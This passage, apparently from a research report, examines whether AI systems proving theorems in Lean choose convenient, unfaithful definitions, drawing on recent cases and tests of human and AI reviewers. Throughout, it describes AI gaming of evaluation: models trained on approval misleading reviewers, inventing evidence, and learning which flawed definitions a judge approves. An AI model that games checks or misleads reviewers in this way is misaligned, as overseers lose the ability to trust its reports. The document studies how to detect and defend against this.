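|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | The specification of a given program | Yes | No |
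| Huang and colleagues | The formal statement of a given problem | No | Yes |
| Tan | A program and its proof | Yes | No |
| LongCat team | The proof and the text around a fixed theorem | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | The specification of a problem | No | Yes, with tests |
| Kim and colleagues | All the formal terms and axioms | No training | No training |

The LongCat team's method for producing training data comes close to combining rewards for proofs and reviewer approval. For each problem, the system writes several formal statements and keeps those that compile and that an AI judge approves. It then tries to prove different versions, which raises the chance of proving at least one. Any version that is easier to prove because it is slightly unfaithful is more likely to end up among the proved theorems. But the model learns to write statements from all the approved versions, whether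 or not they have proofs, so it gets no direct reward for writing a statement that is easy to prove.

All of these studies also used problems that already had a clear meaning. Some of the problems were ambiguous or badly written, but none asked a model to define a concept on which experts disagree. With such a concept, a judge would find it harder to tell a convenient definition from a reasonable interpretation, and the model would have more definitions to choose from.

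In a direct test, experimenters could ask a model to define each of a set of informal concepts and prove something useful about it. They would then train three copies, rewarding one for accepted proofs, another for reviewer approval and the third for both, and measure the share of convenient definitions before and after training. Someone other than the training reviewers would need to judge which definitions were convenient, because a definition that had fooled those reviewers during training would probably fool them again.

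## What experts found in AI-written theorems, 2025–2026

AI systems proved several prominent theorems in Lean in 2025 and 2026, and experts compared some of the formal statements with the questions mathematicians had meant to ask. The comparisons identify which mismatches occur and what a reader has to know to find them. Nobody tested the same system before and after training, so these cases can't show that training caused a mismatch.

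### Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124. People had written the formal statement beforehand.

The problem is whether one can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding powers of a few starting whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each starting number at most once. The assumption is that the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each starting number *d*, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

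In the easier version of the problem, 1 counts as a power of every starting number, because *d*⁰ = 1. This version has a short proof:

1. List all the powers in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27.
2. Suppose the powers listed so far add up to *S*, and that one can make every number from 0 to *S* with them. If the next power *x* is at most *S* + 1, adding it extends the range to *S* + *x* without a gap.
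3. The next power is always small enough. For each starting number *d*, the powers below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding these amounts for all the starting numbers gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions add up to at least 1.

The harder version leaves out the 1s, and more generally any fixed number of the smallest powers. It also requires that the starting numbers have no common factor, because even numbers, for example, can't add up to an odd one. The short proof fails here because the list starts at 3, so no sum equals 1 or 2. There are later gaps too, such as 15, which no combination of 3, 4, 7 and 9 makes. The hard question is whether the gaps eventually stop.

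In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), knowledgeable readers quickly found that the AI system Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions of the problem. Within an hour of the first post, Kevin Buzzard suspected an issue with the formal statement and asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm it. About two and a half hours later, Bloom explained that Aristotle's solution was correct and that Erdős really did ask this version, in two fairly obscure collections from 1997. The original 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked the harder version, to which the AI proof appeared to contribute nothing.

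Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswrote it. But he noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant what he wrote.

Training couldn't have led Aristotle to weaken this statement, because Aristotle didn't write it. But a different kind of selection may have brought the problem to public attention. Developers run their systems on many open problems and announce the ones they solve, so problems that are easier than intended will be overrepresented in the announcements, just as weak statements are when an AI researcher keeps only what it can prove. Joseph Myers, another participant in the discussion, suggested testing AI systems on a whole collection of formalized problems and reporting every success, failure and misstatement, which would show how common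 such cases are.

### Lean files that leave out the main theorem

OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026. Buzzard writes in the Xena post that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had released the code alongside the papers without claiming that it stated their main theorems.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture compares the multiplicities of two related algebraic objects. Multiplicity measures how far a point is from being smooth. The main result in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers this impressive in itself, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily and mistakenly think that Lean had checked the full conjecture.

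His impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formalizations were still incomplete. That would explain the pattern without reward hacking, because a system working through a paper tends to finish the easier results first. But if training carelessly gave full credit for any paper with an accepted Lean file, a system would get the same reward for formalizing a corollary as for formalizing the main theorem.

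The 13% figure doesn't count files that state the right theorem but rely on an unfaithful definition, so it isn't an error rate for the definitions. Buzzard writes that nobody has yet systematically run the necessary checks on many of the papers, although he has no reason to expect them to fail. For some theorems, just reading the statement is a large job. He mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib.

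### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that its motion stops being smooth. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem simultaneously for about 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying the proof took another 17 hours.

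In OpenAI's proof, a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Whether the force matters depends on which question one wants to answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for the problem, and its official description lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them.

| Official statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | The fluid's motion always stays smooth |
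| B | Repeating in every direction | None | The fluid's motion always stays smooth |
| C | Unbounded | Allowed | The motion can stop being smooth |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Allowed | The motion can stop being smooth |

OpenAI says that it has proved C and D. The force gives a prover more freedom, and without a further condition it would make the problem trivial. The main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

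where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* the force. Anyone could choose a velocity that grows without limit and then set *f* to whatever makes the two sides equal. But that force would normally grow without limit too, and the official description requires a force that stays smooth for all time. This condition is what makes C and D hard.

The Next Web's reporter treats the force as a possible obstacle to the prize and interprets OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt within the company. The reporter is guessing at OpenAI's motives, and the official wording of C and D explicitly allows a force. Still, the proof doesn't settle A or B, so it leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force.

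The AI system didn't weaken the problem here, because people had written the four statements long before. At most, OpenAI or its system took a short list of acceptable statements and picked the ones that were easiest to prove, and OpenAI said which ones they were. An AI researcher that defines corrigibility would have many more definitions to choose from, and no institute would have decided in advance which were acceptable.

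Bastounis and colleagues also objected that some intermediate results in the written proof don't match the Lean code, which OpenAI's repository describes as formalizations of the results in the paper. Besides the lemma that needs one more derivative in Lean than on paper, they point to a bound on an effect of the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the flow. The closest bound in Lean also depends on a second measure, and its proof uses a different argument. One can't derive the paper's bound from the Lean version by eliminating the second measure.

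They don't say whether the written proof is correct. The mismatches fit the procedure they describe, in which the system only has to get the final theorem accepted. That goal could have come from the instructions for this task, so the mismatches aren't evidence of what the system learned in training.

Their paper also argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. This applies to the worst case, and some mismatches can be easy to find. When they pointed ChatGPT to the lemma about derivatives and asked for discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

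### What it means for quantum Yang–Mills theory to exist

The Yang–Mills case is the most relevant to this report because the experts had to decide on the right statement of the theorem before they could judge whether OpenAI had proved it.

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed equations that generalize electromagnetism. Physicists later used them to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. The main difference from electromagnetism, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, is that gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, act on each other. They have the kind of charge that the strong force acts on, whereas photons, which carry the electromagnetic force, have no electric charge and barely affect each other. The interaction between gluons makes the theory much harder to analyze.

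Physicists get reliable predictions from Yang–Mills theory using approximations and computer simulations. But *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the blog 4 gravitons, explains that nobody had proved there was an exact, consistent theory behind those approximations. One common approximation replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. Using it to show that the theory exists would require proving that the results approach a definite limit as the grid gets finer, and that the limit has the properties a Yang–Mills theory should have.

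Jaffe and Witten wrote *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the Yang–Mills problem. They acknowledged that mathematicians didn't yet have "even a precise definition of quantum gauge theory in four dimensions" (gauge theories are the broader family that includes Yang–Mills theory), so they listed requirements for a solution.

In the free field, a much simpler theory, particles never interact. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, proved in Lean that a free field in four dimensions satisfies a standard set of general axioms for quantum field theories. The table applies Jaffe and Witten's requirements to a free field whose particles have mass.

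| Requirement | Meaning | Does the free field meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| General axioms | The theory respects relativity, has no negative energies, and treats regions that light can't connect as independent | Yes |
| Non-triviality | Particles interact | No |
| Matching fields | The theory has quantum fields corresponding to the quantities one can build from the Yang–Mills field strength | No |
| Short-distance behavior | The theory agrees with asymptotic freedom, the prediction that the force gets weaker as particles get closer together | No |
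| Mass gap | Every state other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy | Yes |

OpenAI hasn't proved the mass gap, which is the other half of the prize problem. But the table shows that a mass gap alone wouldn't identify the theory as Yang–Mills. The statement "a quantum field theory with a mass gap exists in four dimensions" sounds close to the prize problem, yet the free field is enough to make it true. A proof of it could be long and valid without involving Yang–Mills theory.

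Less obvious substitutes are possible too. At very short distances, the Yang–Mills theory of the strong force behaves more and more like eight separate copies of electromagnetism with no charged particles. Those copies don't interact, but they might still satisfy a theorem that required only the roughest features of short-distance behavior. To rule them out, the theorem would have to require the smaller corrections that asymptotic freedom also predicts.

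### Disagreement about the axioms

Even the general axioms are controversial. *Formalization of QFT?*, a blog post by Peter Woit (2026) about the free-field proof, said that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory. The proof used a definition by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, which requires a probability measure, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible configurations of a field. Woit suspected that the researchers had passed over an older definition, by Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader, because it would have made the proof "too easy".

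If he is right about their motives, these researchers chose the definition that made the theorem harder, which is the opposite of what the selection argument predicts. Human reviewers tend to value difficulty, so their approval could sometimes discourage convenient definitions. But a harder definition isn't necessarily more faithful. Woit's main complaint was that the Glimm–Jaffe definition doesn't fit the theories that matter most in fundamental physics, including gauge theories. An AI researcher that wanted to impress reviewers could likewise choose a definition that requires a lot of technical work but has little to do with the target concept.

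The physicist Erhard Seiler added in the comments that neither of the standard sets of axioms is fully appropriate for gauge theories, and that Jaffe and Witten's description doesn't mention this. The axioms may work for quantities that don't depend on how one chooses to describe the field, but Seiler thought it was unclear whether those quantities capture all the physics. He had once tried to write axioms for a different set of quantities and called the results "somewhat ugly". A theorem could therefore meet every official requirement and still leave some physicists unsatisfied.

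The blog 4 gravitons had expected this kind of disagreement to keep AI from solving the problem soon. The obstacle seemed partly social, because someone would have to persuade other experts that a particular approach had actually solved it.

### What the Yang–Mills committee found

OpenAI announced its result on October 26, 2026, after sending it to David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering asymptotic freedom. Gross formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. These reviewers knew the intended question unusually well. Jaffe had helped write both the official problem and the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, and Douglas had worked on the free-field proof in Lean.

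On November 3 the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones, and whether the Lean proof matched the informal one. According to Antipov, the committee published a positive assessment on November 10 that also listed several unresolved questions. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written proof was 1,147 pages long. The committee planned to release the Lean version first.

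The committee described the main problem in its fourth statement, on November 25. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the first version was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

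The November 25 statement doesn't specify what the original theorem left out, but its wording suggests that the gap concerned the features that distinguish Yang–Mills theory from other quantum field theories. If so, the gap is most likely in the requirements about matching fields and short-distance behavior, since many other theories would satisfy the general axioms.

The formal theorem was faulty, but OpenAI's construction turned out to be good enough to prove the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove that there is a prime number greater than 100, but formalizes only the claim that there is an odd number greater than 100. If the proof uses 101, a reviewer can check that 101 is prime, and the intended theorem follows. A proof that uses 105 would also satisfy the formal theorem, but it wouldn't help prove the intended one because 105 isn't prime.

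This is some evidence that the system did not exploit the weak theorem. A system looking for the easiest way to satisfy it might have stopped at a simpler object that failed the stronger tests. But the evidence is limited, because if the theorem was only slightly too weak, it may not have allowed any simpler object. It is also unclear whether a person or an AI system wrote the formal theorem.

Lean couldn't have revealed the weakness, because loosening the definition in an existence theorem only makes it easier to find something that satisfies it. In the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, omitting a group from the list would have made the theorem false.

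The committee's success depended on unusually good conditions. Physicists already had detailed predictions about how Yang–Mills theory should behave at short distances, which helped make stronger tests possible. The question was also famous enough for five leading specialists to spend weeks on it. Even so, by late November they had assessed only OpenAI's first submission. The committee released the remaining material on November 25, labeling each item as not yet assessed by any of its members. Gross's group is also examining a wider claim about the full theory of the strong force and completions of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.

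### Sorting the cases by cause

The table lists the most likely cause of each mismatch. None is clearly due to a human misstatement, although the mismatch in problem 124 would be if Erdős miswrote the problem.

| Case | Who supplied the formal statement | How it differed from the intended claim | Who pointed it out | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 124 | People, based on a version Erdős published | Easier than the 1996 version | Bloom | Ambiguous source, or possibly a human misstatement |
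| About 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean files | OpenAI | Left out the paper's main theorem | Buzzard | Incomplete formalization |
| Navier–Stokes, main theorem | OpenAI, following official statements C and D | Allows a force, so it doesn't settle the unforced question | OpenAI | Official problem with several versions |
| Navier–Stokes, intermediate results | OpenAI's AI system | Weaker or different bounds from those in the paper | Bastounis and colleagues | Incomplete formalization of the written proof |
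| Quantum Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI | Too weak to identify the theory | The committee | Weak statement supplied by the AI side |

None of these cases by itself shows that training selected for convenient definitions. The Yang–Mills theorem comes closest, because the side that wanted to prove the claim also supplied the weak statement. But a careful human could have made the same mistake with a concept that had no precise definition. Attributing the mistake to training would require knowing who wrote the theorem, what the rewards were, and whether earlier versions of the system wrote weak statements less often.

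These cases are also weak evidence of how common such mismatches are, since they involve well-known problems or a highly publicized release. Experts had a reason to read the statements closely, which they may not have for an ordinary paper. Seiler's experience suggests that less prominent work may be worse. He wrote that people kept sending him AI-assisted attempts to solve the Yang–Mills problem, and that most were worthless and usually overlooked the problem with the axioms.

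## Whether reviewers notice an unfaithful definition

The Yang–Mills committee noticed that a formal theorem was slightly too weak, but its five members knew the subject unusually well and spent weeks on one submission. Most reviewers have less time and know less about the concept. Rewarding their approval reduces the pressure toward convenient definitions only if they reject enough of those definitions. In the earlier illustrative calculation, reviewers who approved 90% of faithful definitions had to approve fewer than about 11% of convenient ones to keep the share of convenient definitions from rising.

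### Mathematics that impresses readers

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people there admired mathematics they couldn't judge. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts on a scale from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He added a sentence with an equation for "sequential effects" to one abstract, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned sequential effects.

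| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The average effect was small compared with the differences between raters, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

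People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology weren't swayed by the equation, which is reassuring, although Eriksson didn't test whether their training was the reason. But anyone who understood the equation could see that it had nothing to do with the research. In an unfaithful definition, the mathematics is usually correct and the fault is in how the definition relates to the concept, so a mathematician who has never thought about corrigibility may miss it.

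Names can also mislead people who know the mathematics. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives the example of a library in which `IsPrime` means "prime and greater than 3". Lean can then prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who trusts the name will think the theorem covers 2 and 3, for which it is false.

Experts make mistakes of this kind. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) describes an exercise from a linear algebra textbook that uses the letter F for either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet, an expert-curated collection of formal statements, included a version that covered only the complex numbers. Other experts later corrected it. The book explains the notation well before the exercise, so a reviewer who compared only the exercise with the Lean code could easily have missed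 the problem.

### Training a model to win approval

Reviewers face a harder task if a model has learned from their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on an automatic imitation of human ratings. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

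Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more correct. People also approved more of the wrong work. In one version of the story task, they approved 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterward. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try.

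Later work weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The automatic judge that supplied the reward didn't see the stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated one of the three training setups with a newer model, a prompt that let it reason before answering, and full stories for both the model and the judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two setups, and they don't dispute that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead.

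The correction bears on definitions because a judge that has never seen the story can only reward answers that sound right, much like a reviewer who reads a theorem and a polished explanation but not the definitions. When the judge had the full story, training on its approval made the model more accurate. So reviewers who can see everything relevant may well push an AI researcher toward faithful definitions. But for a concept like corrigibility, there is no complete text that a developer could give the reviewer.

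*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that training on approval can improve ratings and make language more misleading. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements). A theorem about an unfaithful definition resembles paltering because the theorem is true but readers may take it to mean something else.

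### AI judges

AI judges can read far more definitions than people can. To test them, Feng and colleagues built FaithAlign, a set of 460 mathematical statements and definitions paired with Lean versions. Four experts in mathematics and Lean matched phrases to the corresponding pieces of code and labeled each match faithful or unfaithful. They marked 750 defects in 296 of the items. The AI judges had to match and label the items in the same way.

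The main score is F1, which combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of reported defects that are real.
- Recall is the share of real defects that the judge reports.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of statements has ten defects, and a judge reports eight, of which four are real. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is about 44%. A judge that reports everything would have low precision, and one that reports only the most obvious defect would have low recall, so neither would get a high F1. FaithAlign also gives partial credit when a judge marks roughly the right place.

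GPT-6 Astra had the highest defect F1 of the eight models, at 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the unfaithful items, but in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When an item had two defects, Astra found exactly one of them 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other.

Yet a reviewer needs only one defect to reject a definition. When any defect reported by Astra counts as a verdict of unfaithful, its balanced accuracy was 93.1%. Astra could therefore be good at judging whether to reject a definition even if it misses some of the defects that need fixing. An AI researcher that repaired only the reported defect would often submit a definition that still had another. The published figures imply that Astra found the defect in about 71% of items that had just one.

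Those results depended on Astra having the surrounding text and, where necessary, a written assumption that settled an ambiguity. Feng and colleagues removed this information from another 146 items. In 85 of them, whether the Lean version was faithful then depended on how one interpreted the original. Astra recognized this in only 28.2% of cases, and otherwise called the Lean version faithful (25.5%) or unfaithful (46.3%). When the text specified an interpretation, Astra was right about both possibilities in 96.9% of cases, so its main difficulty was noticing that the original allowed more than one interpretation.

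A request to define corrigibility is like the items with missing information. An AI judge may assume one interpretation without saying so, and approve a convenient definition that happens to match it. Restricting the judge's answers can make this worse. One prompt in *LeanReviewBench* (2026), another test of AI judges, allows only "aligned" or "misaligned", so the judge can't report that the original claim is ambiguous.

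In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested judges on definitions separately from other statements. They took 200 definitions and other statements from graduate textbooks, had an AI model write Lean versions that compiled, and labeled each version as faithful or not. GPT-5.2 judged 86% of the definitions and 80% of the other statements correctly. CriticLean, a smaller model specialized for this work, scored 80% and 75%. GPT-5.2's prompt included examples from the same collection of textbooks, which probably helped. Every judge could also compare the Lean code with a textbook definition, which a reviewer of a new concept wouldn't have.

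### Research with no formal standard

In his essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith explains that conceptual research is especially hard to hand over to AI because it is hard to evaluate. People can test empirical work with experiments and check mathematical proofs, but to decide whether a new way of thinking about a problem is right, they have to judge the reasoning itself, as they do in philosophy. Choosing a definition of corrigibility is conceptual work, even if Lean checks every theorem that follows, and the checked proofs can make the whole paper look easier to evaluate than it is.

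Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical alignment research, because experiments provide feedback. He expects success there to help with conceptual research too. For example, AI systems could test methods of supervising other AI systems, or test whether good behavior learned on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is one of the few measurements of AI judgment about research that has no formal standard. Experienced AI safety researchers individually scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. *TASTE* kept only the judgments that researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs.

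The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the scores were statistically close to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

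Human reviewers have difficulty here too. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because researchers had clear preferences. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement was only 53%. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others happened because someone had misread a proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading quickly, so reviewers of a definition have good reason to compare interpretations before they vote.

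TASTE used proposals for experiments, so it doesn't directly measure whether anyone can recognize a faithful definition. Experts can check the answers to some conceptual questions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a measure of conceptual reasoning that includes 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second expert validated them all. Another 130 questions cover a model's attitudes in decision theory, and Anthropic leaves those out of the score. Questions about a definition may divide in the same way. Reviewers can determine whether an agent that never halts meets a definition of safety, but they may disagree about whether a manipulative agent that obeys shutdown requests should count as corrigible.

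### Reviewing the meaning before the proof

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) explains that a reviewer can learn what a Lean project's main theorem means by checking its statement and every definition it depends on, including the definitions behind those definitions, until they reach a trusted library. Reviewers don't need to check lemmas used only in the proof, because if Lean has accepted the complete proof, even a strange lemma can't make a faithful statement false.

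*EconCSLib* (2026) describes a system for formalizing research in economics and computation. To make definitions easier to check, the system requires a short file for each paper containing only its definitions and theorem statements. The proofs can run to more than 100,000 lines. Reading the short file still isn't enough if its definitions depend on others in a large AI-written library, as in the classification of finite simple groups.

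Mickus and Petkevičius tried their approach on a collaborative project to find faster ways of multiplying large integers. The project had ten goals, five marked "Proved". Lean had correctly accepted all five proofs, but only three of the formal statements covered the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers.

Reviewers should read the statement before the AI researcher tries to prove it. Once there is a long proof, correcting the definition may mean discarding the proof, which gives everyone a reason to accept a doubtful definition. After approving the definitions, the reviewers can lock the file.

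It also helps if someone who hasn't seen the original request explains in ordinary language what the Lean code means. For the off-switch example, the explanation would be something like "There are two possible states. Nobody presses the switch in either of them. Whenever someone presses the switch, the agent halts." A second person comparing this explanation with the request for a definition of safety would immediately see the problem.

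The request has to come from somewhere other than the code. *MechAlign* (2026) describes 501 review tasks from Lean projects. In 200 of them, the descriptions came from documentation that software had generated from the Lean code. A match between the code and such a description shows only that the two are consistent. If an AI researcher wrote a convenient definition and then described it accurately, the definition and description would match.

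The person who explains the code also has to know Lean's conventions. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives AI judges a list of them, including that dividing by 0 gives 0 and that the integral of a function that can't be integrated is 0. Suppose an AI researcher defined an agent's failure rate as the number of shutdown requests it ignored divided by the number it received. An agent that had never received a request would look perfectly obedient, because its failure rate would be 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0.

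Finally, reviewers need a list of every assumption that the formal version adds. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes a system for AI research on causal inference that displays each statement in a paper beside its Lean version. The system labels every assumption that appears only in the Lean version and shows the definitions each statement uses. Readers can then judge whether the two versions mean the same thing.

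### Two tools for comparing papers with Lean code

Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, describe LeanTrail, a tool that shows which parts of a paper a Lean project has formalized. It works in four steps:

1. Software lists the paper's definitions and theorems, and finds up to 20 pieces of Lean code that might match each one.
2. A language model decides whether each candidate is equivalent to the paper's version, matches it only partially, or doesn't match. The model sees the statements but not the proofs.
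3. Separate software checks whether the proof is complete, including everything it depends on.
4. Fixed rules combine the answers into one of five labels, from "Formalized" to "Missing".

Because of this separation, the language model can be wrong about what a statement means, but it can't make an unfinished proof look finished. In one project, LeanTrail marked a theorem as only a partial match because the paper requires a single constant that works in every case, while the Lean version allows a different constant for each case.

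Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three Lean projects. It labeled 91.8% of them correctly with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. But half of the items were missing from the Lean code, so they are a weaker test of whether a judge detects subtle differences.

The two judges made different mistakes. When Gemini labeled an item "Formalized", it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it gave the label to only 52.4% of the items that deserved it, often rejecting the others over harmless differences. These percentages are rough because only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized. If the judges' labels determined the reward, Gemini would sometimes reward an unfaithful definition, while GPT-6 Sol would often withhold the reward from a faithful one, which could push an AI researcher toward wording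 that closely follows the paper.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that keeps a paper's author involved. AI agents divide the paper into definitions and results, look for errors and ambiguities, then write and prove the Lean versions. If the context makes one interpretation of a statement most plausible, the system adopts it and shows the author, who can change it. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, the system stops and asks the author. The final report lists every interpretation, added condition and correction.

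The system's developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, on treatment effects in extreme events, five of the seven results didn't hold as printed, and the developers accepted weaker or more restricted versions. The system recorded 94 interpretations for that paper. In the second paper, all twelve results were provable as printed. In the third, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that it couldn't repair without giving up the claim. The developers chose the papers and judged whether the interpretations were right, so nobody has independently measured how often the system misinterprets what an author meant.

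If an AI researcher had written the paper, such a system would have to put its questions to the people who requested the definition instead, because the AI researcher could interpret an ambiguous definition in whichever way kept its theorem true. Those people may not have ready answers to 94 questions about corrigibility, but they would at least see from the questions which choices the AI researcher had made.

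### The shortage of experts

Careful comparison took FaithAlign's experts about eight person-months for 460 items, or nearly three hours per item at 160 working hours a month, although they did more detailed marking than an ordinary reviewer would. At that rate, checking the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 would take about 800 hours. It would probably take much longer in practice, because FaithAlign's items come mostly from textbooks and a research theorem may depend on thousands of lines of new definitions. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* adds that even a complete review of a library covers only one version, so later updates need checking too.

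AI can reduce how much experts have to read. Nie and Ye (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe a filter that proposes a specific error in a mathematical solution and then checks several times whether the error is real. They set it to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions. On two sets of problems, it reduced the number of invalid solutions experts would have to review by 52% and 34%. A version with additional training reduced that number by 83% and 41%.

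The filter checks solutions for errors, and a valid proof about a convenient definition may not contain any. The filter could still help if it suggested specific mismatches, such as "this model has no state in which anyone presses the switch", because checking a suggested mismatch is easier than finding one.

Experts can also detect a widespread problem by reading only a sample of definitions. Suppose 10% of an AI researcher's definitions are convenient, and an expert has a 50% chance of noticing each convenient definition they read. If the expert reads 60 definitions chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one convenient definition is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This works only if the sample is random, because if authors or an AI judge choose the definitions, the expert may never see the most misleading ones.

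### When the verdict is the reward

The table shows the results of the earlier calculation at different levels of reviewer accuracy. It assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on faithful and convenient definitions, and it keeps the original chances of finding a proof, β = 0.1, and a starting convenient share of 10%.

| Reviewers' accuracy | Test with a similar score | Convenient share after training |
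|---|---|---|
| 50% | Guessing | 79% |
| 60% | Best model on TASTE | 60% |
| 77% | Researchers on TASTE (estimate) | 24% |
| 86% | GPT-5.2 on textbook definitions | 13% |
| 93% | GPT-6 Astra on FaithAlign | 7% |

Reviewers have to judge correctly about 89% of the time to prevent a rise in convenient definitions. The tests measure different tasks, so one can't predict from the table what would happen with any particular judge. The results do suggest that today's best AI judges could discourage convenient definitions when the intended meaning is clear, and that reviewers whose accuracy is close to chance would do little to prevent such definitions.

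A judge also tends to repeat its mistakes, whereas the table assumes they are random. LeanTrail's judges gave the same label to 96 or 97 of the 98 items in all three runs, and models tested on FaithAlign missed nearly two-thirds of the defects in all three attempts. An AI researcher could therefore learn which convenient definitions a judge always approves.

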